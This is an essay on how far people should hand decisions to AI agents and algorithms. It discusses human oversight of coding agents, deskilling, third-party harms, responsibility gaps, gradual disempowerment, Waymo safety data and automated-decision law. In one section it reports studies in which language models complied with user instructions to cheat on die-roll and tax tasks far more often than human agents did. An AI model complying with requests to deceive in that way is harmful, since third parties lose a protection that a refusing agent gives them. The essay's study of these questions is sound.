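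New Zealand's Accident Compensation Corporation handles about two million injury claims a year. In 2018 it designed software that could accept straightforward claims but could not decline any, and staff handled the doubtful ones. The software could still waste public money by accepting a bad claim, but it could not wrongly refuse an injured person. Ruth could apply the same idea by letting an agent pay bills that match last month's and send her the rest. She would then spend her time on bills that need a decision rather than approving a long list.

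### How people supervise AI agents

Most of the data on how people supervise agents comes from software developers, because they were early users. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of a coding agent's requests for permission to run a command. Most of the commands were probably safe, so the figure alone doesn't show that anyone was careless.

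Anthropic therefore paid 1,053 professional testers to work with the agent in a test environment, and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. At those rates, checking an agent that was right 90% of the time would be worth $1.70 per booking to Ruth at first and 50 cents later, both less than the $2 worth of effort it takes her.

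The company published these figures to support replacing the requests with its own automatic check, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also had no code of their own to lose, and people might take more care on a real project. Even so, a system that relied on them to stop dangerous commands seems unlikely to be safe.

The same users were far more critical of the agent's plans, rejecting 39% of them. A plan may contain more to disagree with than a single command, but users are also asked about plans less often and have views on what the plans cover. Ruth would probably supervise better by reviewing one complete itinerary than by approving each search, seat and payment.

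People change how they supervise as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with the company's agents. New users let the coding agent act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. The share was over 40% among users with about 750 sessions, according to unofficial notes on the study by jc-aiwiki, which also report that the rate of interruptions rose from 5% to about 9%. These users may have learned to let the agent work and step in when something looks wrong, which is a reasonable way to use limited attention, but the figures don't show whether they stepped in at the right moments.

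### Losing the skill to take over

Some of the best evidence on how software affects skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and software can highlight possible growths on the screen. In a 2025 study from Poland, doctors working without the software found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of examinations before being exposed to it and 22.4% afterwards, according to HMP Global Learning Network's *AI exposure may reduce polyp detection skills*.

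A fall of six percentage points would matter a great deal to patients, but the software may not have caused it. Sánchez points out that the study only compared two periods, so other things could have changed between them. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, gives a similar warning in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025).

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using the software. They recorded how often each doctor found a growth of at least 5 mm.

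| Doctors | Before | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors did better while they had the software. Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients and found that neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than at the start. So the trial detected no loss of skill, but it also gave no clear evidence that the less experienced doctors had learned anything lasting.

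The trial was too small to settle the matter. For the experienced doctors, its margin of error includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. It also excluded growths under 5 mm, which the software is especially useful for finding, so it could have missed a decline in spotting them. In a smaller study, however, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) looked back at the records of six doctors and concluded that training with the software improved their later work.

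These doctors still held the camera and watched the screen. If an agent booked all her flights, Ruth would do none of the work, so she might lose more skill than they did, though the colonoscopy studies can't show how much.

### What Ruth needs to take a decision back

Ruth can only really override an agent if she finds out that something is wrong while she can still act on it. She also needs another option and a way to stop depending on the provider.

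#### Notice

A short message about the agent's few unusual decisions is better than a complete log, which the user won't read. Buijsman and colleagues suggest that a system should warn its user when a case is unlike those in its training data, or when it may lack a relevant fact. They describe NarxCare, a program that estimates whether a patient may be addicted to opioids from the medicines she has bought. It can count painkillers prescribed for her dog, so a doctor should get a warning when some of the prescriptions came from a vet. The researchers admit that such warnings still need testing. The popular kinds of explanation for an AI's answers have not made people better at rejecting wrong ones.

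#### Time to intervene

The time Ruth needs to veto a decision depends on her as well as on the agent. Drivers who trust a self-driving system more take longer to react when they have to take over. A veto period that is long enough for someone watching the screen may be too short for someone who stopped watching months ago. If an airline allows free cancellation for a day and the agent reports once a week, she will usually learn of a booking too late to cancel it for free.

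#### A usable alternative

If the dosing program fails, Ruth can rely on her clinic instead of doing everything herself, provided that it still has her records and somebody there answers the phone. She must also be able to choose the alternative without a penalty. Doctors who prescribe more opioids than NarxCare advises may lose their licence or face prosecution, so they have little freedom to disagree with it. Laws that require human oversight could fail for the same reason if the person in charge suffers for overruling the algorithm.

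#### Practised skill

Ruth can compare what it costs to keep her booking skill with what the skill saves her. An agent that is right 90% of the time is worth $53 per booking to her, $8 more than her own bookings. If she books every tenth flight herself to stay in practice, she gives up an average of 80 cents per flight. Suppose that without practice her accuracy would fall from 80% to 60%, which would cost her $20 on each flight she had to book without the agent. Practice is then worthwhile if she expects to be without the agent for more than about 4% of her flights. This calculation leaves out any help that practice gives her in spotting the agent's mistakes.

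#### A way to leave the provider

A person who can stop an agent may still be unable to replace it. Ruth's savings should be in an account in her own name that she can reach without the program. She should have a copy of her records and instructions in a format that another service can read, and she should be able to cancel the agent's access to her email and bank. If the dosing program holds her only copy of five years of blood-pressure readings, she may have little choice but to accept a higher price or a changed model from its provider.

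She can test all these conditions by switching the agent off for a week, once or twice a year, at a time when not much depends on it. If she can't find her passwords or doesn't know which tablets to take, she has learned that she could take the decision back only in principle.

### Skills that people can let go

Requiring Ruth to stay good at everything she delegates would defeat much of the purpose of delegating. Danaher lost little when his bank took over his budgeting. Buijsman and colleagues give the example of calculators, which have made people worse at mental arithmetic without much harm. People who do calculations in high-risk work don't need regular practice without a calculator, because calculators are far more reliable than AI systems and their serious failures are easier to notice. Buijsman and colleagues think people who share high-risk tasks with an AI do need regular practice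 without it.

A person can reasonably let a skill go if she will rarely have to manage without the tool, if she would notice when it failed, and if somebody else could help her in time. Finding cheap fares easily meets these conditions, but flying a plane doesn't, because nobody can board mid-flight to help. The answer may differ for a whole profession. Floridi and colleagues warn that if medicine or aviation as a whole lost its skills, a malfunction or an attack on the AI could leave nobody able to take over.

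Ruth can also give up part of a skill. She doesn't need to know how to work out the right dose of her tablets if she can still recognise one that is obviously wrong, such as four tablets instead of one. She can do this because she managed her own doses before she had the program. Someone who used the program from her first prescription might never learn to. Buijsman and colleagues describe students who gave better feedback on each other's work with prompts from an AI, and did significantly worse once the prompts stopped. They argue that people still need to learn some skills they will later hand over, as children learn arithmetic before they rely on a calculator. A new patient might benefit from setting her doses with a nurse for a few months before she lets the program do it.

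## Effects on other people

Ruth can consent to risks to herself, but not to risks to other people. If she lets a car drive her to work, a cyclist on the same road also faces the risk without having agreed to it. So even the weakest claim about delegation, that Ruth *may* delegate, depends on how it affects other people.

A landlord who lets an agent choose his tenants has the same problem. Suppose he owns a large block of flats, and 90 of every 100 applicants would pay their rent. When he decides himself, he turns away 9 of the good applicants and accepts 4 of the bad ones. The agent turns away 27 good applicants and accepts 1 bad one. A bad tenant costs him $3,000, but turning away a good one costs him only $100, because somebody else soon applies. For every 100 applicants, his mistakes cost him $12,900 and the agent's cost him $5,700, so he gains $7,200 by delegating. But if each of the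 18 additional good applicants the agent turns away loses $500 on more searching and temporary lodging, they lose $9,000 in total, more than he gains.

This agent is not misaligned with the landlord, since it pursues exactly what he wants. Susienka's *Bearing the Moral Weight* gives a similar example, in which a bank wants its system to screen out risky borrowers even if it also screens out some safe ones. In the break-even rule, *r* and *p* were Ruth's own gains and losses. When other people bear the result, the rule has to include their gains and losses as well.

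Adding up everyone's gains and losses may still not be enough. Suppose that over a given distance, Ruth's driving would injure four people in cars and two pedestrians, while a self-driving car would injure one person in a car and three pedestrians. The self-driving car would injure fewer people overall, but pedestrians can object that it makes Ruth safer by putting them at greater risk. Her own willingness to use the car is a poor guide to whether that is acceptable. *Consumers Object to Algorithms Making Morally Relevant Tradeoffs* (Dietvorst and Bartels, 2022) cites research in which people wanted their own self-driving car to protect its passengers above all else, but wanted other people's cars to sacrifice passengers for the greater good.

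Effects on others can also favour delegating. If the car also injured fewer pedestrians, they would want Ruth to use it. Her pleasure in driving is part of *v*, the value of choosing, but only she enjoys it, and a pedestrian could reasonably ask why he should face a higher risk for it. People already accept some danger from others who drive for fun, so a slightly safer car would not oblige her to stop driving, but a much safer one might.

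### Delegation and dishonesty

Delegating can also make people more willing to do wrong. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* describes 13 studies by Nils Köbis and colleagues, published in *Nature* in 2025, with more than 8,000 participants. In the main task, participants saw a die roll and earned more money for reporting a higher number. Some reported the number themselves, while others had a machine report it, which they instructed in one of three ways.

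| How participants reported the roll | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| By themselves | 95% |
| By writing a rule for what the machine should report for each number | About 75% |
| By choosing whether to train the machine on data from an honest player, an occasional cheat or a constant cheat | About half |
| By setting a seven-point scale between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | 12–16% |

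People cheated more when they delegated, whether or not they had chosen to, so dishonest people's liking for delegation can't be the whole explanation. The less explicitly they had to ask for a lie, the more of them cheated. Some of those who set the scale towards profit may not have thought about what the machine would do, so the cheating rate among them probably exaggerates how many meant to cheat. But a landlord who tells his agent to maximise his income is in much the same position. The agent might find that families with small children need more repairs and turn them away, even though the landlord would never have written that rule himself.

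The researchers also had people write instructions in ordinary language, for a language model or for another person. They found some evidence that people were more willing to ask a machine to cheat. The difference in compliance was much larger. When told to cheat as much as possible on the die roll, human agents complied 42% of the time and GPT-4 complied 93% of the time. In a game about declaring income for tax, the rates were 26% and 61%. The human agents could earn a bonus for complying, so many gave up money to stay honest. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 also complied more often than people did. Newer models may refuse more often, but in these studies a human agent gave third parties protection that the software mostly didn't.

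General appeals to behave ethically did little to stop the models from cheating. An explicit instruction from the user not to cheat in that particular task worked best. A landlord who wants to cheat won't write one, but an honest landlord should tell his agent not to reject anyone for having children, rather than just telling it to be fair.

Delegation doesn't always make people behave worse. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that people cooperated more when they delegated to artificial agents in a game where a group has to raise enough money to avoid a shared loss. A selfish player in that game could cause a loss for everyone, including herself, whereas a cheat in the die-roll task earned more. The paper also describes an older experiment in which people who delegated to other people tended to pick whoever would donate the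 least on their behalf. Using a go-between to avoid an awkward act is therefore not new, but software is cheaper than a person and follows instructions more reliably.

### Why people object to machines making moral decisions

Many people think a machine should not make certain decisions about others, however well it makes them. In *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*, Bigman and Gray asked participants in the United States and Canada to rate how acceptable it was for a human or a machine to decide. The table gives the average ratings on a scale of 1 to 5, where 5 is the most acceptable.

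| Decision | Human | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | 4.33 | 2.80 |
| Whether to release a prisoner on parole | 3.42 | 1.80 |
| Whether to operate on an injured child, who then dies | 2.81 | 1.91 |
| Whether to operate on an injured child, who then recovers | 3.43 | 2.71 |

The last row matters most because the machine and the doctor made the same choice with the same good result. Participants' belief that machines can't fully think or feel statistically explained much of the aversion. Yet when a machine spoke in an expressive voice and said it had emotions, people rated it as only slightly more able to feel and no more acceptable as a decision-maker.

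When people could compare the doctor and the machine directly, better performance made them more likely to choose the machine. If both succeeded 75% of the time, 7% of participants chose the machine. If the machine succeeded 95% of the time and the doctor 75%, 72% chose the machine. But when separate groups each judged only one decision-maker, raising its success rate from 75% to 95% did not significantly change how acceptable they found it.

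Dietvorst and Bartels offer a different explanation, that people expect an algorithm to maximise one measured outcome and ignore everything else. They asked participants to imagine being customers of a health insurer and rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they would be to leave if the insurer changed how it decided which medicines to cover. The average was 2.10 for a new human employee and 2.91 for an algorithm. When the insurer trained them to decide purely by measurable costs and benefits, the averages rose to 2.66 for the employee and 3.08 for the algorithm. About half of the original 0.81 gap therefore remained when both used the same method.

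These findings help separate the reasons in the objection from mere reactions. The worry about maximising is a reason, because an algorithm may leave out something that matters. For example, an applicant might have missed two months' rent while she was in hospital, and a good landlord would want to hear about it. The same worry applies to a landlord who follows a rigid checklist, but not to an agent that takes proper account of her explanation. The remaining gap is harder to defend on these grounds. An objection that people drop once they see the doctor's success rate beside the machine's also doesn't seem to be a good reason against using the machine.

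Even a mere reaction can cause distress, which the landlord should count as a harm to his applicants. But distress can't settle the matter, since some patients would also be distressed to have a foreign doctor. The reaction may also weaken with familiarity. The more recent paper *A moral Turing test* notes that a substantial proportion of people now seem willing to delegate moral decisions to AI.

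Dietvorst advises organisations to consider giving a human the final say when a decision has a clear moral impact, according to his business school, Chicago Booth. This should make the decision feel more acceptable. It improves the decision only if the human considers it carefully, and people who supervise a reliable system often stop doing so. If the landlord approves every rejection without reading it, his applicants are reassured that a human decided, but the decisions are no better than the algorithm's.

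### Who answers for the harm

Suppose Ruth's self-driving car hits a cyclist while she is reading. She wasn't steering, the engineers could not have predicted what the car would do in that situation, and nobody can sensibly blame or punish the car. Some philosophers conclude that no one is properly responsible and call this a responsibility gap. In *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, Friedman distinguishes people who doubt that such gaps exist from those who think they exist but are no cause for worry and those who think they are a real problem.

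Those who doubt the gap can say that Ruth is responsible for her choice to delegate. In *Inscrutable processes*, Ferreira points out that even if nobody can explain a particular output, people chose the algorithm's training data, goal and role. He argues that an algorithm's makers and clients can both be held accountable for those choices. The landlord may not know why his agent rejected a particular nurse, but he knows that he told it to maximise income and let it reject people without review.

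This deals well with careless delegation. It is less clear what Ruth did wrong if she checked the car's safety record, kept its software up to date and used it only on roads it could handle. Perhaps nobody is to blame, as when a careful driver hits a child who runs into the road. The case would then be an ordinary accident and not a new moral problem, although such cases could become more common as people delegate more.

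The cyclist may still feel that something is missing. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, argue that the dispute continues an older one about how much responsibility depends on "reactive attitudes", feelings such as resentment and gratitude that people have toward one another because of how they behave. If being responsible means being a fitting target of resentment, the cyclist has no one to resent, because Ruth chose her car carefully. But if it means having to explain what happened and put it right, Ruth or the manufacturer can do that.

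A law can also set in advance who will pay, for example by making the manufacturer compensate anyone the car injures, whether or not the manufacturer was careless. The cyclist would not have to prove fault, and the manufacturer would have a reason to prevent crashes. A similar rule could change the landlord's decision. If he had to pay $500 to every good applicant he or his agent turned away, his own mistakes would cost him $17,400 per 100 applicants and the agent's $19,200, so he would go back to deciding himself.

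Liability works only if someone can detect the harm. A cyclist knows that a car has hit him, but a rejected applicant seldom knows why the landlord rejected her and can't easily prove that she would have paid the rent. Rules about choosing tenants therefore need more than liability, such as a duty to give reasons, regular audits of who gets rejected, or human review of rejections before they take effect.

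### Tragic choices

A gap in responsibility might sometimes be welcome. Danaher (2022) argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that people often face choices in which moral considerations conflict and no option satisfies them all. Suppose the landlord has one cheap flat left and two families who badly need it. One has spent a year in a hostel, and the other has a sick child who needs to live near the hospital. Whichever family he chooses, he will fail the other.

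Danaher says the landlord could cope with such a choice by persuading himself that it was not really tragic, by accepting responsibility and living with the guilt, or by handing the choice to somebody else. Persuading himself is dishonest, and the guilt may be heavy, especially for someone like a doctor who makes such choices every week. Handing the choice to a colleague moves the guilt to the colleague. A machine would not feel any guilt, and Danaher calls handing the choice to one a "reduced cost form of delegation". He says people can have this benefit only if they accept that some responsibility gaps are good.

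Susienka would object that the family who loses the flat deserves a decision by a person who appreciates what is at stake for them. She argues that people in certain roles, such as judges and doctors, owe such a decision to those in their care. A doctor owes it to a patient who cannot have a life-saving treatment, even if a machine would have reached the same correct decision. Susienka thinks handing the decision to a machine wrongs the patient by denying her respect, and diminishes the doctor, who stops exercising responsibility. She concludes that people should have a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases, and that the public should debate which ones.

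Her argument is strongest where a relationship already exists. A landlord who evicts a tenant of twenty years owes the tenant more than a notice from an agent, but he probably owes less to a stranger who fills in a form. Susienka treats driving separately, partly because a driver often has no time to take back control. In a half-second crash, neither Ruth nor the car could give the cyclist the kind of attention Susienka has in mind.

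People also accept some decisions that nobody deliberates over. If the two families had equal claims, a lottery would be a fair way to choose between them, and the losing family could not reasonably complain that it took no account of their situation. An algorithm differs from a lottery because it applies a standard that someone chose, such as time on the waiting list. The landlord remains responsible for that standard, but he can take on the responsibility once, when he sets the rule, rather than again for every family.

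The relief Danaher describes also comes from the same moral distance that seems to have made people cheat in the die-roll experiments. The distance that spares a conscientious landlord some guilt would let a greedy one evict a family without thinking about them. The argument is safest when limited to choices that remain tragic after a person has looked for a better option, for example by asking whether another flat will soon be free. The landlord can also ease his burden without abandoning the family that loses. He could let an agent apply a rule he is willing to defend, and then tell the family the result himself.

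### When sensible delegations add up badly

Delegation can do harm even if every person who delegates has good reason to. Suppose 10,000 good tenants each apply for five flats. If each landlord decides for himself and wrongly rejects 20% of good applicants, and their mistakes are independent, about three of the 10,000 will be turned down everywhere. If all the landlords switch to the same program, which wrongly rejects only 10%, each makes half as many mistakes. But the program rejects the same people every time, so 1,000 good tenants will be turned down everywhere.

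Real landlords share prejudices, so their mistakes are not independent and the true difference would be smaller. But shared software can also reproduce shared prejudices, and a biased program can affect people in every court that uses it, not just those who appear before one biased judge. Susienka discusses COMPAS, a program that American courts have used to predict whether offenders will commit another crime. It more often wrongly rated black people as high risk and white people as low risk. The company that owns COMPAS rejects many of the criticisms.

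Algorithms that set prices can create a similar problem. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development mentions a rental platform that promised its AI tool would maximise profit, and the tool allegedly ended up fixing prices illegally. A landlord who follows such a tool's advice may only be trying to charge the market rent, but if most landlords in a city follow it, the tool can raise the market rent, leaving tenants with nowhere cheaper to go.

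Floridi and colleagues worried about whole professions losing their skills, and the same worry applies to everyday tasks. If nearly everyone had let their driving skills lapse and a faulty update stopped every self-driving car in the city at once, few people would be able to drive an ambulance.

#### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) extends this kind of reasoning to society as a whole. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and officials, so neither can ignore what ordinary people want for long. If AI does more of the work and the thinking, institutions will need people less. People may still vote and choose what to buy, but with less influence over institutions. The losses could also reinforce each other, for example if companies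 that no longer need many workers use their wealth to shape laws and public opinion. This could happen without anyone intending it or any AI rebelling, through a series of sensible decisions to use cheaper or better systems, and it could be permanent.

In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Krook (2025) takes the argument further by supposing that AI acts in humanity's best interests. He compares the outcome to a conservatorship, in which a court appoints a guardian for someone who can't manage her own affairs. He argues that once AI decides much better than people do, deciding anything themselves will seem irrational, and they will lose the skills to do so. His argument assumes that nothing can adequately compensate for a loss of autonomy. That may be true of losing control over one's whole life, but the benefits of letting an agent book a flight can outweigh the small loss of control. The argument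 also assumes that people will delegate whenever they would get a better result, but they also value choosing for themselves, and some choices have no best answer.

The main reply to both arguments is that people who delegate can remain in charge. They could still own the systems, vote and change the law, and a faithful agent could help them do all of this better, for example by reading a planning proposal they would never have time to read. Ferreira adds that people have long relied on processes they can't inspect. A patient follows medical advice without repeating the research behind it, and a citizen lives under laws that her representatives negotiated. He calls this a division of deliberative labour and argues that it lets people achieve more than they could alone.

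The comparison is helpful but incomplete. Ferreira assumes for the sake of argument that the process gives people what they want, but Kulveit and colleagues doubt that it will keep doing so. The older division of labour also relies on people who can refuse. A clerk can leak a document and a soldier can decline to fire, just as most human agents in the die-roll study declined to cheat. If software replaced them, a government or company would lose some of the people who now restrain it, even if the software did exactly what its owner asked.

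Evidence could help decide between these views. If people remain in charge, a city that votes to stop using a tenant-screening program should be able to do so within months and at modest cost. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, such reversals should become rarer and more expensive as delegation spreads, even when most people want them. Researchers could also check whether governments become less responsive to citizens as taxes on work supply a smaller share of their revenue. Countries that depend on oil revenue offer a rough comparison, though they differ from others in many ways. For shared errors, the most useful figure would be how often one landlord after another rejects the same good applicant, which no single landlord can see in his own records.

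## Setting a threshold in practice

People deciding whether to let an algorithm act mostly use one of five forms of threshold. Two people who accept the same evidence about an algorithm can reach opposite verdicts because they use different forms.

| Form | When the algorithm may decide | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Break-even | When it does as well as the person, after allowing for effort and the value of choosing | The estimates are wrong and it is really worse |
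| Required margin | When it beats the person by a set amount, such as half as many crashes | People go without an algorithm that would have helped them |
| Minimum standard | When it reaches a fixed level, however well people do | The level ignores what would happen otherwise |
| Ban | Never | The rule stays the same when the algorithm improves |
| Sliding scale | When it reaches a level that rises with the stakes | Somebody misjudges the stakes |

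The break-even rule gives the best average result if its estimates are right, so anyone who prefers another rule needs a reason. A margin allows for errors in the estimates or an unnoticed decline in the algorithm's performance. A minimum standard is useful when people do badly. If a clinic's staff get 50% of doses right and a program gets 55% right, the program is better, but the clinic should probably look for a third option. A ban suits cases where someone is owed a human decision or where nobody can measure the results. A sliding scale sets the strictest requirements for the decisions that could do the most harm.

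### Driverless cars

In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation compared policies that would let people use driverless cars once they were 10%, 75% or 90% safer than the average American driver. According to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*, the 10% policy could prevent thousands of deaths over 15 years, and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30, compared with waiting. In RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives*, Kalra calls waiting for flawless cars "a clear example of the perfect being the enemy of the good".

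A made-up example shows why waiting does so badly. Suppose human drivers kill 1,000 people a year in some region. Driverless cars could take over all the driving today with 10% fewer deaths, and would improve steadily to 90% fewer in ten years. A region that waits for the better cars gets them at the same time as a region that starts now, but about 5,000 more people die there in the meantime.

Waiting can save more lives only if early use slows or stops the improvement. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) describes two crashes that shut down individual companies' driverless programmes. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and a car run by Cruise later dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. If a backlash in the example took the cars off the road after one year and kept them off until year 15, the early start would save about 140 lives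 and then lead to 4,500 additional deaths. The case for a low threshold therefore depends partly on how people react to the first deaths.

#### What the public asks for

Most people seem to want much more than a 10% improvement. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2019), Liu, Yang and Xu asked 499 people whether they would accept various levels of traffic risk, either from driverless cars or from ordinary ones. Driverless cars had to be four to five times as safe as ordinary ones for people to tolerate both equally. Half the respondents hoped for a risk about a hundred times lower than today's.

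Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, found similarly extreme demands in three studies with 4,566 participants. They attribute them partly to aversion to algorithms and partly to people's belief that they drive better than average. That belief would be a good reason to demand more if it were true, since someone who has half as many crashes as the average driver would be less safe in a car that is only 10% better than average. But far too many people believe they drive better than average for all of them to be right, and a pedestrian has no reason to care how well a driver thinks she drives.

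#### What the crash data show

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, published its latest safety results in September 2026. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June. The table gives Waymo's figures for injury crashes per million miles.

| Area | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
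| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |
| All five | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

The cars pass a break-even test in every city. If a regulator instead required them to be five times as safe as human drivers, meaning 80% fewer injury crashes, they would pass in San Francisco and fail in Phoenix, even though they had fewer injury crashes per mile in Phoenix. The required margin is measured against human drivers, so it is easier to meet where people crash more often.

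A minimum standard leads to different decisions. A limit of 0.7 injury crashes per million miles would allow the cars in Phoenix, San Francisco and Austin but not in Los Angeles or Atlanta. Atlanta would keep its human drivers, who have 6.44 injury crashes per million miles, because the cars' rate of 0.81 is slightly above the limit.

#### The human benchmark

All these comparisons depend on how researchers measure human driving. Waymo's benchmark uses police reports from the same areas and excludes freeways. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where the cars drive most, and it raises the human injury rate to account for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that go unreported. It doesn't adjust for the time of day, because nobody publishes suitable figures on when people drive.

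The benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers. That suits a city estimating how the cars would change its injury figures, but Ruth should compare the cars with whoever would otherwise drive her. If she has half as many injury crashes as the average driver, the cars have 64% fewer overall than she does, not 82% fewer.

The choice of benchmark matters most when the margin is small. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. The cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall, and 90% fewer than people driving recent models with modern safety features. These figures imply that people in recent models had about a fifth fewer injury claims than drivers overall. A driverless car with 10% fewer injury claims than drivers overall would still have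 more than people in recent models.

An independent comparison found results similar to Waymo's overall, though not in every city. Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund, read reports of 736 crashes involving driverless cars from several companies, some with a human supervisor on board. They judged that 22% of the crashes were, or might have been, serious enough for a reasonable person to report to the police. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer such crashes than people over about 50 million miles, and 81% fewer injury crashes.

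The result for police-reportable crashes ranged from 76% fewer in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the cars had driven relatively little. In San Francisco it was 35% fewer, while Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes there. The two studies count different crashes over different periods. Waymo also gives extra weight to the streets its cars use most, which tend to be busier and more dangerous, and this probably also explains part of the gap.

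#### Chance and missing data

A threshold should also specify how certain the evidence has to be. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million miles, gives confidence intervals, the ranges of values reasonably compatible with the data. Waymo's cars had a 96% lower rate of injury crashes between vehicles at intersections than human drivers did (interval 87% to 99%). Their rate of crashes there that set off an airbag was 91% lower (interval 76% to 98%). Both estimates meet a required reduction of 80%, but the airbag result fails if a regulator requires the low end of the interval to reach 80%.

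Waymo's latest figures imply about 3 crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, compared with about 58 for human drivers over the same distance. If the 58 is exact, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from about 85% to 99%. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to test its effect on deaths alone, so a regulator who insisted on proof of fewer deaths would still be waiting, despite strong evidence about serious injuries. The interval also accounts only for chance, not for error from a badly chosen benchmark.

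Outsiders can apply a threshold based on crash rates only to Waymo, because no other company publishes the necessary mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the need for mileage by comparing the mix of crash types for all driverless operators with the mix for human drivers. Its results are consistent with those of the Waymo studies, but a company could have the same mix as a safe operator and ten times the crash rate. IIHS also warns that the current crash reporting system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously. A regulator who sets a threshold needs to require the data that would show when a company no longer meets it.

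Waymo treats "safe enough" as a separate claim from "safer than people". It judges whether new software is safe enough before release, by testing whether the system meets criteria meant to rule out unreasonable risk. These criteria set a minimum standard, and crash data serve as a check afterwards.

### Laws on automated decisions

Lawmakers have mostly avoided setting accuracy thresholds. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing someone a loan would usually count, while recommending a film would not. The right depends on the stakes and on whether a human took part, so it applies in the same way whether the program is right 60% or 99% of the time.

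In practice, this is a ban with exceptions. A company may use a fully automated decision if it needs one to make or carry out a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still give their view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. Ruth can therefore agree to let a lender's program decide on her loan and still challenge the result.

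A company might try to avoid the article by having one firm calculate a score and another make the decision. The EU's Court of Justice ruled on such a case in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a lender a poor score for a loan applicant, and the lender refused the loan. SCHUFA argued that it had supplied only a score. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. A lender that also checks other evidence can still dispute how strongly it draws on the score.

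In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with a more permissive rule, in force since February 2026. A company may now make most significant decisions by algorithm alone if it tells the people affected and lets them put their case, contest the result and obtain human intervention. A lender in the EU still needs an exception to the ban on such decisions. The UK keeps a stricter rule for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records.

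The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, including many that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Article 14 requires designs that let a human supervisor understand the system's limits, override its output, stop it and stay aware of automation bias. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and until August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

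California's law of September 2026 concerns employers who let AI alone decide whom to fire. Such a rule, like Article 22, achieves little if a manager confirms every dismissal without reading it. The UK Act tries to deal with this by counting only "meaningful" human involvement. A regulator could test whether a manager's involvement is meaningful with catch trials, planting a few known errors among the proposed dismissals.

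This approach is easier to defend for dismissals than it would be for driving. Investigators can count crashes, but people often disagree about whether a dismissal was wrong, so it would be hard to say how accurate an employer's program had to be. A worker may also be owed an explanation from someone with the power to change the decision. The drawback is that a program that was fairer than the managers would face the same restriction as a worse one.

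### Permission rules for software agents

An agent like Ruth's makes too many small decisions for a person to judge each one, so it needs a rule that it can apply while it works. Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, propose a rule that they call a probabilistic delegation envelope. The agent may take an action *a* without asking only if

Pr(*a* is authorised) ≥ *α*(*R*(*a*))

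Here *R*(*a*) is the severity of the action, and *α* is the required level of confidence, which never falls as severity rises. An action counts as authorised only if it fits the task, is based on permitted information, uses a permitted method and falls within the agent's authority.

In one example, a company's agent rebooks an employee's trip after a meeting has moved. It may hold a seat and draft a message without asking if the new flight is domestic, is in the same cabin and costs at most $200 more. It has to ask before doing anything else. It must also use prices less than 15 minutes old and the current travel policy, because a cheap fare is no use if it breaks a rule that changed last week.

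It is harder to be sure that an action meets all four requirements than to be sure of each one. If the agent is 95% sure that the action meets each requirement, and its doubts are independent, it is only 81% sure that the action meets all four. To be 99% sure overall, it would need to be about 99.75% sure of each.

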